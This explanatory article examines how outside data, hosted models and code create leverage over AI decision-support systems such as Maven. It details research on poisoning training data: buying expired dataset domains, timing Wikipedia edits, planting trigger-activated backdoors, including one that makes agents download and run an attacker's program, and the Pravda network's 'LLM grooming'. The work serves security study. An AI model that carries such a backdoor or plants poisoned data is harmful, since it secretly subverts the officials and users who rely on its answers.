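# The cognitive supply chain: how outside data, hosted models and unverified code give others leverage over AI decision-support systems

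## What an AI decision-support system depends on

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to help a person decide, by gathering, sorting or interpreting information or by proposing options. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when programmers wrote its rules by hand as elaborate decision trees. Developers now train much of it on data instead. They have added models that recognize objects in images, models that analyze signals, and large language models, which draft briefings and answer questions in ordinary language.

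Hardly any users build all of this themselves. The satellite pictures may come from one company and the language model from another, while strangers maintain much of the code. The cognitive supply chain of a decision-support system is all the outside data, models, services and code on which its output depends. The term has no standard definition, and "cognitive" means only that what is supplied goes into a judgment. A leverage point is a dependency in that chain that someone else can withhold, alter or observe to the user's disadvantage.

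### Maven Smart System

The best-known working example is Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, which makes software for combining and analyzing data, took over the work. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months, it would reach about 80,000 in 2026. NATO bought its own version in March 2025, and Janes, the defense publisher, has reported installations at alliance headquarters in the Netherlands and Belgium.

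*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines AI decision-support systems by six functions. The software collects many kinds of data in a continuously updated store. It generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, and automates some of the steps that carry out a decision. It also shares the store with other authorized users and exchanges data directly with older military systems, so nobody has to retype it.

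In practice, the user sees a map built from many data sources. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, Maven used 179 separate sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select one, compare the time, distance and fuel that different aircraft or weapons would need to reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts had previously spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data.

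Supporters most often quote a figure about staffing. With Maven, about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure compares an exercise with a war, and it measures the speed and staffing of the process, not whether the targets were the right ones. It is also a rough measure of dependence, because 20 people cannot do the work of 2,000 by hand if a component fails.

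Suppose an officer asks Maven whether armored vehicles have gathered near a certain bridge since yesterday, and what could reach them within the hour. Much of Maven's internal design is secret, but published accounts of its functions allow a plausible reconstruction of how it would answer.

The system uses imagery from the military's own drones and satellites and from commercial operators such as Maxar. Computer-vision models then label the vehicles. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a US government body, has overseen the production of these models. The next step is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when the officer asks a question and gives them to a large language model along with the question. The documents might be intelligence reports or files that users have uploaded. Most come from government, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that such systems can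 also take in social media and purchased data feeds. A Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform connects the question and the documents to the language model. When CSIS described the system in 2026, that model was still Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon had already ordered its contractors to remove it. Palantir also supplies the software that connects the stages and the screen on which the officer sees the answer. The system has also incorporated technology from other companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. If the officer approves an artillery strike, Maven can send the order directly to the Army's fire-control system.

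A decision-support system also depends on supplied definitions, which are easy to overlook. Before a screen can show a unit as "ready" or a movement as a "threat", somebody has to define those words in terms of data. Software engineers call such a scheme of categories an ontology. In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, Kamien (2026) argues that contractors own these definitions in today's command platforms and can change them without notice. He imagines a warning threshold tuned to one adversary. When a different adversary moves its forces, the display stays green although an experienced regional analyst would call the situation amber, and she cannot show her commander where the software's assumptions differ from hers. Kamien runs a firm that sells to national security clients, and he cites no case in which a changed definition misled a commander,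 though his point about ownership does not depend on one.

### An invented crisis desk

Maven is too large and too secret to take apart piece by piece. A smaller case is easier to reason about, and the one that follows is invented. The foreign ministry of a mid-sized country runs a crisis desk, whose staff advise the minister on matters such as whether to evacuate an embassy. Their decision-support system has five outside dependencies:

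- an imagery feed from a foreign satellite company;
- a news archive, which the software searches for retrieval;
- a hosted model, meaning a model that runs on a supplier's computers, which the desk reaches over a network through an API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another);
- a downloaded fallback model of the open-weight kind, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines;
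- a package, which is a published piece of reusable code that other programs install and depend on. This one routes each request to the hosted model, or to the fallback if the hosted model does not respond.

An officer asks whether the road from the embassy to the airport is still open. The software fetches the morning's images and recent articles that mention the road, then sends them through the routing package to the hosted model. The officer then sees a short summary with two suggested routes. Each of the five suppliers, or someone who has gained access to one, could interfere with this exchange in a different way.

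| Dependency | Withholding | Altering | Observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery feed | The company stops or delays pictures of the area | The company lowers the resolution or leaves out a district | Orders for images show which places worry the ministry |
| News archive | The publisher ends the license | Someone plants false articles for the search to find | Search logs show the desk's interests, if searches run on the publisher's servers |
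| Hosted model | The supplier closes the account | The supplier changes the model or its standing instructions | The supplier can log questions and attached documents |
| Fallback model | No effect on the copy in hand; new versions may stop | The developer or an intruder builds in hidden behavior before the download | None, if the model runs without a network connection |
| Routing package | The maintainer removes it; installed copies still run | A malicious update changes requests or answers | A malicious update copies requests and passwords to an outsider |

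Downloading a model removes only two of the three problems. A model on the ministry's own servers will keep running no matter what its developer does, but it will also keep any flaw it had on the day of the download. The routing package is small, but the desk reaches both models through it. If a bad update breaks the package, the desk loses the hosted model and the fallback together.

Withholding is usually obvious because the pictures stop. The practical measure of its harm is replacement time, which is how long the user needs to restore a function after losing its supplier. Observation causes the user no immediate loss and may never be discovered. Alteration is the hardest to deal with because the screen keeps showing plausible answers. An outsider can alter a model without touching the ministry's computers by data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the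 trained model behaves. This may create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, activates it.

A crisis makes all of this worse because there is less time to check. On a quiet day, an officer who doubts a summary can telephone the embassy or ask for a second set of images, but if she has to order an evacuation by nightfall, she may act on the summary without checking it. Kamien reports from his own experience that senior leaders rarely question the categories in their software, and he expects them to question them even less in an emergency.

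There are also fewer substitutes. Other satellite companies and other models exist, but a ministry needs time to sign a contract, pass a security review and test a new component. Even the Pentagon had this difficulty. According to CSIS, its technology chief, Emil Michael, described the department as "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI and explained that connecting a model to classified networks takes a lot of work.

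Suppliers are also subject to their own governments, which are most likely to make demands of them in a crisis. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) lists the laws that make this possible for cloud computing, the rental of computing power in large data centers. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can give American authorities access to data that US companies hold, wherever it is stored. Observers believe that China's National Intelligence Law has a comparable effect. Either government could also forbid its companies to serve a sanctioned customer. An accident on December 7, 2021 showed the effects of such a cutoff on a small scale, when a fault at one Amazon data center in Virginia froze banking apps, warehouses and home security cameras across the eastern United States.

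### Weaponized interdependence

Political science has a well-developed theory of two of the three kinds of leverage, withholding and observing. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set it out in the article *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks are usually uneven, contrary to a common view that trade and communication tie countries together so evenly that none can coerce another without hurting itself. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, because a service becomes more useful as more people use it. Over time, a few members become hubs that carry most of the traffic. This can happen without anyone planning it, and it is hard to undo because anyone who wants to leave must persuade many others to leave too.

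A state can exploit a hub in two ways. It can cut others off from the hub or penalize their use of it (the chokepoint effect), and it can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). To do either, the state needs physical or legal control over the hub and domestic institutions, such as laws and agencies, that allow it to use that control.

The standard example is SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. Banks founded it in the 1970s to replace the telegram and the telex, and by 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year among some 11,000 institutions. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021) recounts how the United States used SWIFT records to trace the funding of terrorist groups after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and how the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into disconnecting Iranian banks in 2012. The internet shows why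 the condition about institutions matters. American agencies could compel internet companies to hand over information, which gave the United States the panopticon, but it lacked the chokepoint because Farrell and Newman found no American law that would have let the government order other countries off the network.

This carries over to AI unevenly. Cloud computing looks very much like a hub. Lehdonvirta and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly 70 percent of the world market for on-demand cloud infrastructure, with three Chinese companies holding much of the rest. A hosted model that runs in one of those clouds is exposed in the same way. The crisis desk's imagery feed is closer to one buyer's ordinary dependence on one seller. That dependence can do just as much harm, but the ministry can end it by finding another seller, without having to get anyone else to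 switch.

The main criticism of the theory, made by Gjesvik (2022) in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, is that it takes for granted that a company will do as its government wishes. His evidence comes from the undersea cables that carry internet traffic across the Atlantic. A consortium of 48 telecommunications providers, many wholly or partly state-owned, built the TAT-14 cable, which went out of service in December 2020. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon increasingly own the newer cables. Gjesvik finds that governments have lost influence as a result, because the new owners are richer, have fewer informal ties to officials, and are better able to refuse. A simple reading of the theory would predict the opposite, since ownership of the new network is at least as concentrated as ownership of the old. In his account, whether a state can use a company's position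 depends on which of them has more power over the other, how far their interests agree, how the network is physically built, and whether people regard the state's demand as legitimate.

Other writers have qualified the theory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the data centers that the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies had around the world in October 2023, and conclude that smaller countries have real choices where there are two rival hubs. Countries with a history of conflict with one of the two powers were much less likely to host its companies' centers, even after allowing for trade. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, warns that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized". He adds that control of a hub makes coercion more likely to be tried than to succeed. American financial sanctions, for example, had not brought concessions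 from Iran or Venezuela. A state that coerces its customers too often may also drive them to build alternatives, although Stuster considers the evidence inconclusive because rising powers would probably build them anyway.

For the crisis desk, Gjesvik's objection matters most. A supplier may protect the ministry by resisting its own government. It may also cut the ministry off for reasons unrelated to any government, such as a dispute over terms of use or a change of business plan. An assessment of leverage therefore has to consider the company and the state behind it separately.

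### How an AI supply chain differs from an ordinary one

Neither chokepoint nor panopticon covers altering. The way people build AI systems explains why it is such a problem for them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides the supply chain into four layers. The data layer collects and prepares material for training and retrieval. The training layer turns data into models. The inference layer combines a model with instructions, retrieved documents, filters and other tools, and delivers answers to users. A shared layer of general-purpose software supports the other three, and includes the programs that install, run and monitor them.

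Much of this is ordinary code, and there is a lot of it. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects, with at least one for each job that an AI system has to do. Those projects name 4,664 packages that they need, and the total reaches 11,508 when it includes the packages that those packages need in turn. Each line of code that an operator chooses brings in nearly four more that the operator did not choose. Any given organization may not run this exact combination, so the numbers indicate scale rather than describe a typical user. A shared component at the bottom can affect every layer at once, much as the crisis desk's routing package affects both of its models.

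However, a programmer can read ordinary code, compare two versions line by line, and often rebuild the finished program from its source to confirm that nobody has tampered with it. These checks do not work for a trained model. Its file consists of typically billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can tell from looking at them how the model will respond to a given question. Retraining the model would not reveal tampering either, because small variations in timing and rounding accumulate over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different numbers.

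This limits what security checks can establish. A digital fingerprint of the ministry's fallback model will show that it is the file its developer published, but not what went into that file. A developer can add an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about how someone made or checked a component, but an intruder who controls the training computers can obtain a valid signature for a model with a backdoor. Testing helps only partly, since researchers have built models that pass the standard tests but still do what an attacker wants when given inputs the attacker has chosen.

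Changes are also harder to notice than in ordinary software, which often stops with an error message when an update breaks it. An AI system that has lost quality keeps producing fluent answers. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a retrieval system that begins to return worse documents after someone changes the model that indexes them, while every dashboard still shows normal speed and no errors. Users of a hosted model may not even learn that it has changed. On one benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent within three months in 2023, and customers had no public changelog and no way to return to the earlier version.

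A language model can also depend on several earlier models and the organizations that made them. Developers commonly make a language model in two stages, which different organizations may carry out: pretraining on a very large body of text, then post-training to shape the model for use. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model depends on both the larger model and the training material. In merging, a developer combines the parameters of several finished models, for example by averaging them, without further training. The crisis desk's fallback model could be a merger of two models, one of them distilled from a third, and carry only the name of whoever published it last.

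A component's provenance is the record of where it came from and what was done to it, and for models this record is often incomplete. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train popular image generators. They recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, and nobody could produce a full list of what to withdraw.

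## Experiments on poisoned training data

Data poisoning is possible because developers train language models largely on text that anyone can publish. Anthropic notes that models like its Claude learn from public text across the internet, including personal websites and blog posts. Anyone who writes such a page is a supplier in the cognitive supply chain, usually without knowing it. Researchers have tested whether a malicious supplier could plant a hidden behavior this way, how much text it would take, and whether the behavior would survive the rest of training.

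### From a web page to a training corpus

A developer usually begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, supplies nearly all the text in several open training corpora. Software then extracts the plain text from each page, leaving out menus and other clutter. Filters drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language, and a small model scores the rest for quality. The pages that remain form the pretraining corpus. Developers measure its size in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads.

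Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's text reaches a training corpus. They found reader comments on 3.4 percent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid disturbing real sites, they replaced the comments on saved copies with poisoned ones, then ran the pages through the software behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The step that extracts plain text kept 71.9 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about a 0.13 percent chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus. The filters did little to single out poison, since pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often (7.2 percent). Online advertisements did not offer an attacker a way in, because the extracted plain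 text does not include them. The estimate covers one set of filters, and it may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show.

Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could change training data and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two practical ways to do it.

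The first attack exploits the fact that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the list was published. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images. They bought a few expired domains, served nothing from them, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether such small amounts matter, they trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had altered 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60 percent of the time.

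The second way to poison training data is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which keep any bad edit they catch. The snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when each one would be copied. Carlini and colleagues calculated, without making any edits, that an attacker could have placed text in 6.5 percent of English articles, although they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to prevent an attack that large. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier to poison, with rates as high as 25.3 percent. That matters for a small country whose government wants a model in its own language, since such models tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

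Researchers looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the image datasets and found none. Six datasets now come with a digital fingerprint for each image, so users can reject any image that has changed. The check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, mostly because site owners had resized or re-encoded the others. The check doesn't work for Common Crawl, because web pages often change for legitimate reasons and nobody has a trusted version to compare them with.

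### 250 documents

Early experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controlled a set percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), for example, used 0.1 percent. Because larger models are trained on more data, an attacker would need far more poisoned text to reach the same percentage, which suggested that the largest models would be protected by their scale.

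Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They trained half of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. For the largest models, this came to 260 billion tokens. They trained the other half, all of the two smaller sizes, on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and trained every combination of model size,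 amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times.

The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They added the trigger to 300 test passages and compared the perplexity of the continuations with and without it. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

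Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035 percent of the training data of a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent of that of a 13-billion-parameter model, a share more than twenty times smaller, yet they had nearly the same effect on both. The team saw the same pattern when they taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger. They saw it again in post-training, when they taught a finished model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding a hundred times more clean examples barely changed the result. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) also found a fixed threshold in post-training, at about 50 poisoned examples.

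Souly and colleagues suggest that a larger model sees more clean text for every poisoned document but also learns more from each example, and that these two effects offset each other. They have not shown that this is the cause, but the consequence for security does not depend on the explanation. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1 percent of the largest corpus in the experiment, he would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used there. If he needs 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, a developer who collects more of the web gives him more places to put them.

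This argument holds for hidden behavior but not for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned models alongside clean ones of the same design and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted ordinary text. Writing Δ for the relative rise in perplexity and ε for the poisoned share of the tokens, they found roughly

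Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If a were 2, as simple theory predicts, halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they propose that this happens because rare examples carry much of the information in language. In either case the damage depends on the share. A vandal who wants to make a model worse at everything has to keep pace with the growth of the corpus, while someone who wants one secret response to one phrase may not.

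Anthropic cautions that the number 250 may matter little to an attacker. The hard part is getting any text into a corpus, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. However, Souly and colleagues left a large gap in the evidence because they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would outlast the post-training that every commercial model goes through.

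### A backdoor that outlasts clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled much of that gap and tested a more dangerous behavior. They built agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so a single memorized command would give lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

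The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the published design of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training data was 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web text, with 0.1 percent replaced by poison. Post-training used only clean data. The models first imitated good answers and commands, then learned to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and finally practiced tasks whose results a computer could check.

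The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of punctuation marks that rarely occurs in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on a particular organization's computers, and the victim would supply the trigger in an ordinary request.

The team also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents showed an assistant responding to the trigger with the command. Others, in the form of manuals, forum answers or change logs, merely stated as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. The statements worked far better. In the largest model, after all training, the natural trigger succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts with statements and on 3.2 percent with demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean post-training overwrites a habit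 of responding but leaves a false belief alone, because nothing in it contradicts the belief. The full results for the stronger kind of poison are these:

| Parameters | Natural trigger, 32 tries | Natural trigger, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

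For the columns for 32 tries, the team put each of about 1,000 prompts to the model 32 times and counted the prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. This is a reasonable measure for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly in its work, since the attacker needs only one success. The rate for a single try is more relevant to an official who asks a question once.

If every prompt had carried the same 1.8 percent risk on each try, 32 tries would have produced at least one success on about 44 percent of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5 percent, so the rare string must have worked repeatedly on a small group of prompts and hardly ever on the others. A tester who tried only a few prompts could easily miss the backdoor.

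Each figure in the table is an average of three training runs, which differed widely. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters and the natural trigger, success in 32 tries ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. Some of the large gap between the triggers may also come from a difference in the tasks. The prompts for the natural trigger were requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a program is a plausible step. For the rare string, the team used unrelated file and system tasks and excluded anything that resembled a download.

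The controls leave little doubt that the poison caused the behavior. Models trained on clean data never produced the malicious command, even when a prompt contained a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06 percent of samples on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. The natural trigger worked equally well on file paths that were in the poison and paths that were not, so the models had learned the general pattern. However, the controls did not include set-up requests with an unrelated path, so they do not show how narrowly the natural trigger works on such requests, where it was strongest.

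Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. On five common benchmarks, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent. After post-training, poisoned models chose the right first word of a command 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the clean model. They got the whole command right 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for the clean model.

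Testing a model straight after pretraining would often have missed the backdoor too. At that stage, the models with 1.7 billion parameters responded to the natural trigger on 2.9 percent of prompts in 32 tries. The first stage of clean post-training raised this to 55.9 percent because it taught them the question-and-answer format in which the backdoor could appear. A ministry that downloads a raw pretrained model, finds nothing wrong and then adapts it with its own trusted data could bring out a flaw that its tests could not have revealed.

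### The same rates in trillions of tokens

A poison rate of 0.1 percent in a corpus of 100 billion tokens amounts to 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 of the short documents that Hu and colleagues wrote. Commercial developers use far more data. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens. The table shows how much poisoned data an attacker would need as the corpus grows, under different assumptions.

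| Poison | In 100 billion tokens | In 1 trillion | In 11 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 100 million tokens | 1 billion | 11 billion |
| 0.0005 percent | 500,000 tokens | 5 million | 55 million |
| Souly's 250 documents | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |

At the document length Hu and colleagues used, 11 billion tokens would be 55 million documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to place a comment on a random page has a 0.13 percent chance of success. If that rate applied to every document, placing 55 million would take about 42 billion attempts. Placing 250 would take about 190,000, which automated posting could achieve. How serious the threat is to the largest models therefore depends heavily on whether an attack requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed percentage of the training data.

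The evidence on this point is thin for the malicious command, because Hu and colleagues could afford only one training run at each lower dose. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string as the trigger, the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 32 tries fell from 20.0 percent at a poison rate of 0.1 percent to 0.8 percent at a rate of 0.01 percent. At the lowest rate, 0.0005 percent, it was 1.4 percent, and the success rate for a single try was 0.07 percent. The same tasks produced no successes without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it was very weak.

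That lowest dose was 2,500 short documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents of the gibberish experiment. Roughly the same volume of poison broke the output of every model in the gibberish experiment but hardly worked in the study by Hu and colleagues. The obvious explanation is that a specific command that must survive post-training is much harder to implant than gibberish. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 of their short documents, the attack failed completely at every model size.

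Hu and colleagues also gave three models of different sizes the same 50,000 documents with the rare string, each in a corpus matched to the size of the model. Success in 32 tries was 0.6 percent in the smallest model, 20.8 percent in the middle one and 0.8 percent in the largest. The number of poisoned documents does not explain these differences, since it was the same for all three, and neither does the poisoned share, which was highest in the smallest model. Chance could account for most of the variation, because each model had only one run and repeated runs at the full dose differed considerably. The most alarming result, 92.7 percent success with the natural trigger, comes only from the 0.1 percent poisoning rate. The researchers did not test that trigger at any dose between 0.1 percent and 2,500 documents, so their data do not show where it stops working.

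### From small models to working systems

The biggest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, and the most capable commercial models are far larger. Success rose with model size in all of the main runs, and Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad at commercial scale. Graf and colleagues, who tested a different kind of poison, found that larger models kept less of its effect after clean post-training. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to a sentence praising the favored company. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, pretraining shifted this preference by about 19 percentage points at almost every size. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift and the two largest kept less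 than 15 percent.

The two results are compatible, because one concerns a fixed response to a trigger and the other a general leaning with no trigger, which is closer to what propaganda published in bulk might produce. Post-training includes many ordinary questions, which could dilute a general leaning but may never affect a response that only an unusual input triggers. Neither trend can safely be extrapolated to a model a hundred times larger. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, which Hu and colleagues did not include.

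Filtering is a second reason for caution about the headline numbers. Souly's team and Hu's team both mixed the poison directly into the training data, so it skipped the filters a web page would have to pass. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of false claims. The backdoor Souly's team planted would probably not survive rewriting, but documents that state a false rule in ordinary prose might.

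Developers also need to know what to filter for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt although neither appeared in its training data, so a search for the harmful response would have found nothing. They poisoned less than 0.005 percent of the tokens, and benchmark scores did not fall. Anthropic points out that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker must act first and defenders can inspect the data and the model afterward. All of Hu's poisoned documents promoted the same web address, for instance, so a developer who discovered one could search for the rest.

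None of these experiments tested a model on the work of a decision-support system. The nearest example comes from medicine. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8 percent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. This is evidence that a small amount of false text can affect advice in a specialized field, though answering medical questions is a different task from weighing reports about an unfolding crisis.

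Hu's team gave its agents the rare string in a short block of surrounding material, such as a chat message or a log extract, that came with an otherwise harmless task. The invented crisis desk's software does much the same when it retrieves news articles and passes them to the model. An attacker who had poisoned the fallback model could put the trigger in a published article and wait for the search to find it. A natural trigger might be the name of a city or an embassy, in which case the attacker would not need to publish anything.

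What the model would do next is less certain. Hu and colleagues implanted one fixed command, and they stress that they have not shown that anyone can implant a response that adapts to its circumstances. A fixed sentence declaring a road safe might be enough to mislead an officer in a hurry, but a convincing distortion of a summary would have to fit the question, the date and the other evidence on the screen. However, the defense Hu and colleagues consider most practical, checking an agent's commands before they run, offers the desk little help. A command to download and run an unknown program is recognizable as dangerous, but to check a sentence saying that the airport road is open, someone has to find out about the road.

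## The Pravda network and propaganda in AI data

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages, may be a real-world attempt at what those experiments simulated. Hardly anyone reads the sites, and several research groups suspect that the operators are writing for AI systems. Hidden triggers are less of a concern than the sheer number of false statements, which a model might learn or a search might find.

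### Millions of articles, few readers

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites on shared infrastructure. Most carried local news for towns in Russia and Ukraine, and the oldest dated from 2013. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine. In June 2023 they launched five under the name Pravda ("truth"), aimed at France, Spain, Poland, the German-speaking countries, and Britain and the United States. Those five published 152,464 articles in less than three months, none of them original. Software copied the text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translated it poorly. One French article, for example, translated the surname of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna,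 as "the Column".

By early 2025 the network was targeting 49 countries, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). About 40 sites published in Russian for parts of Ukraine, and about 70 covered Europe in languages including English, French, Czech, Irish and Finnish. Others targeted countries such as Burkina Faso and Japan, or focused on a single subject such as NATO or Donald Trump. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network*, a monitoring page run by an Atlantic Council research lab, links the operation to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

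The usual estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. Its researchers picked ten of the network's 97 distinct sites at random, counted the articles each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025, and scaled up the average of 213. The estimate is rough. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles in the sample, and without it the average would have been 114. But the sample also missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard and others have since cited the estimate as the number of articles published in 2024, although it is a projection from a few days in 2025.

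The American site received only 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the 67 Telegram channels linked to the network had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, photographs overlapped the text, and scrolling often failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded from this that the intended readers were probably machines. It introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material to make large language models (LLMs) more likely to reproduce a particular narrative. It also offered two other explanations, which could be true at the same time. The operators might want to saturate the internet so that other websites quote them, or to expose people to the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim more believable.

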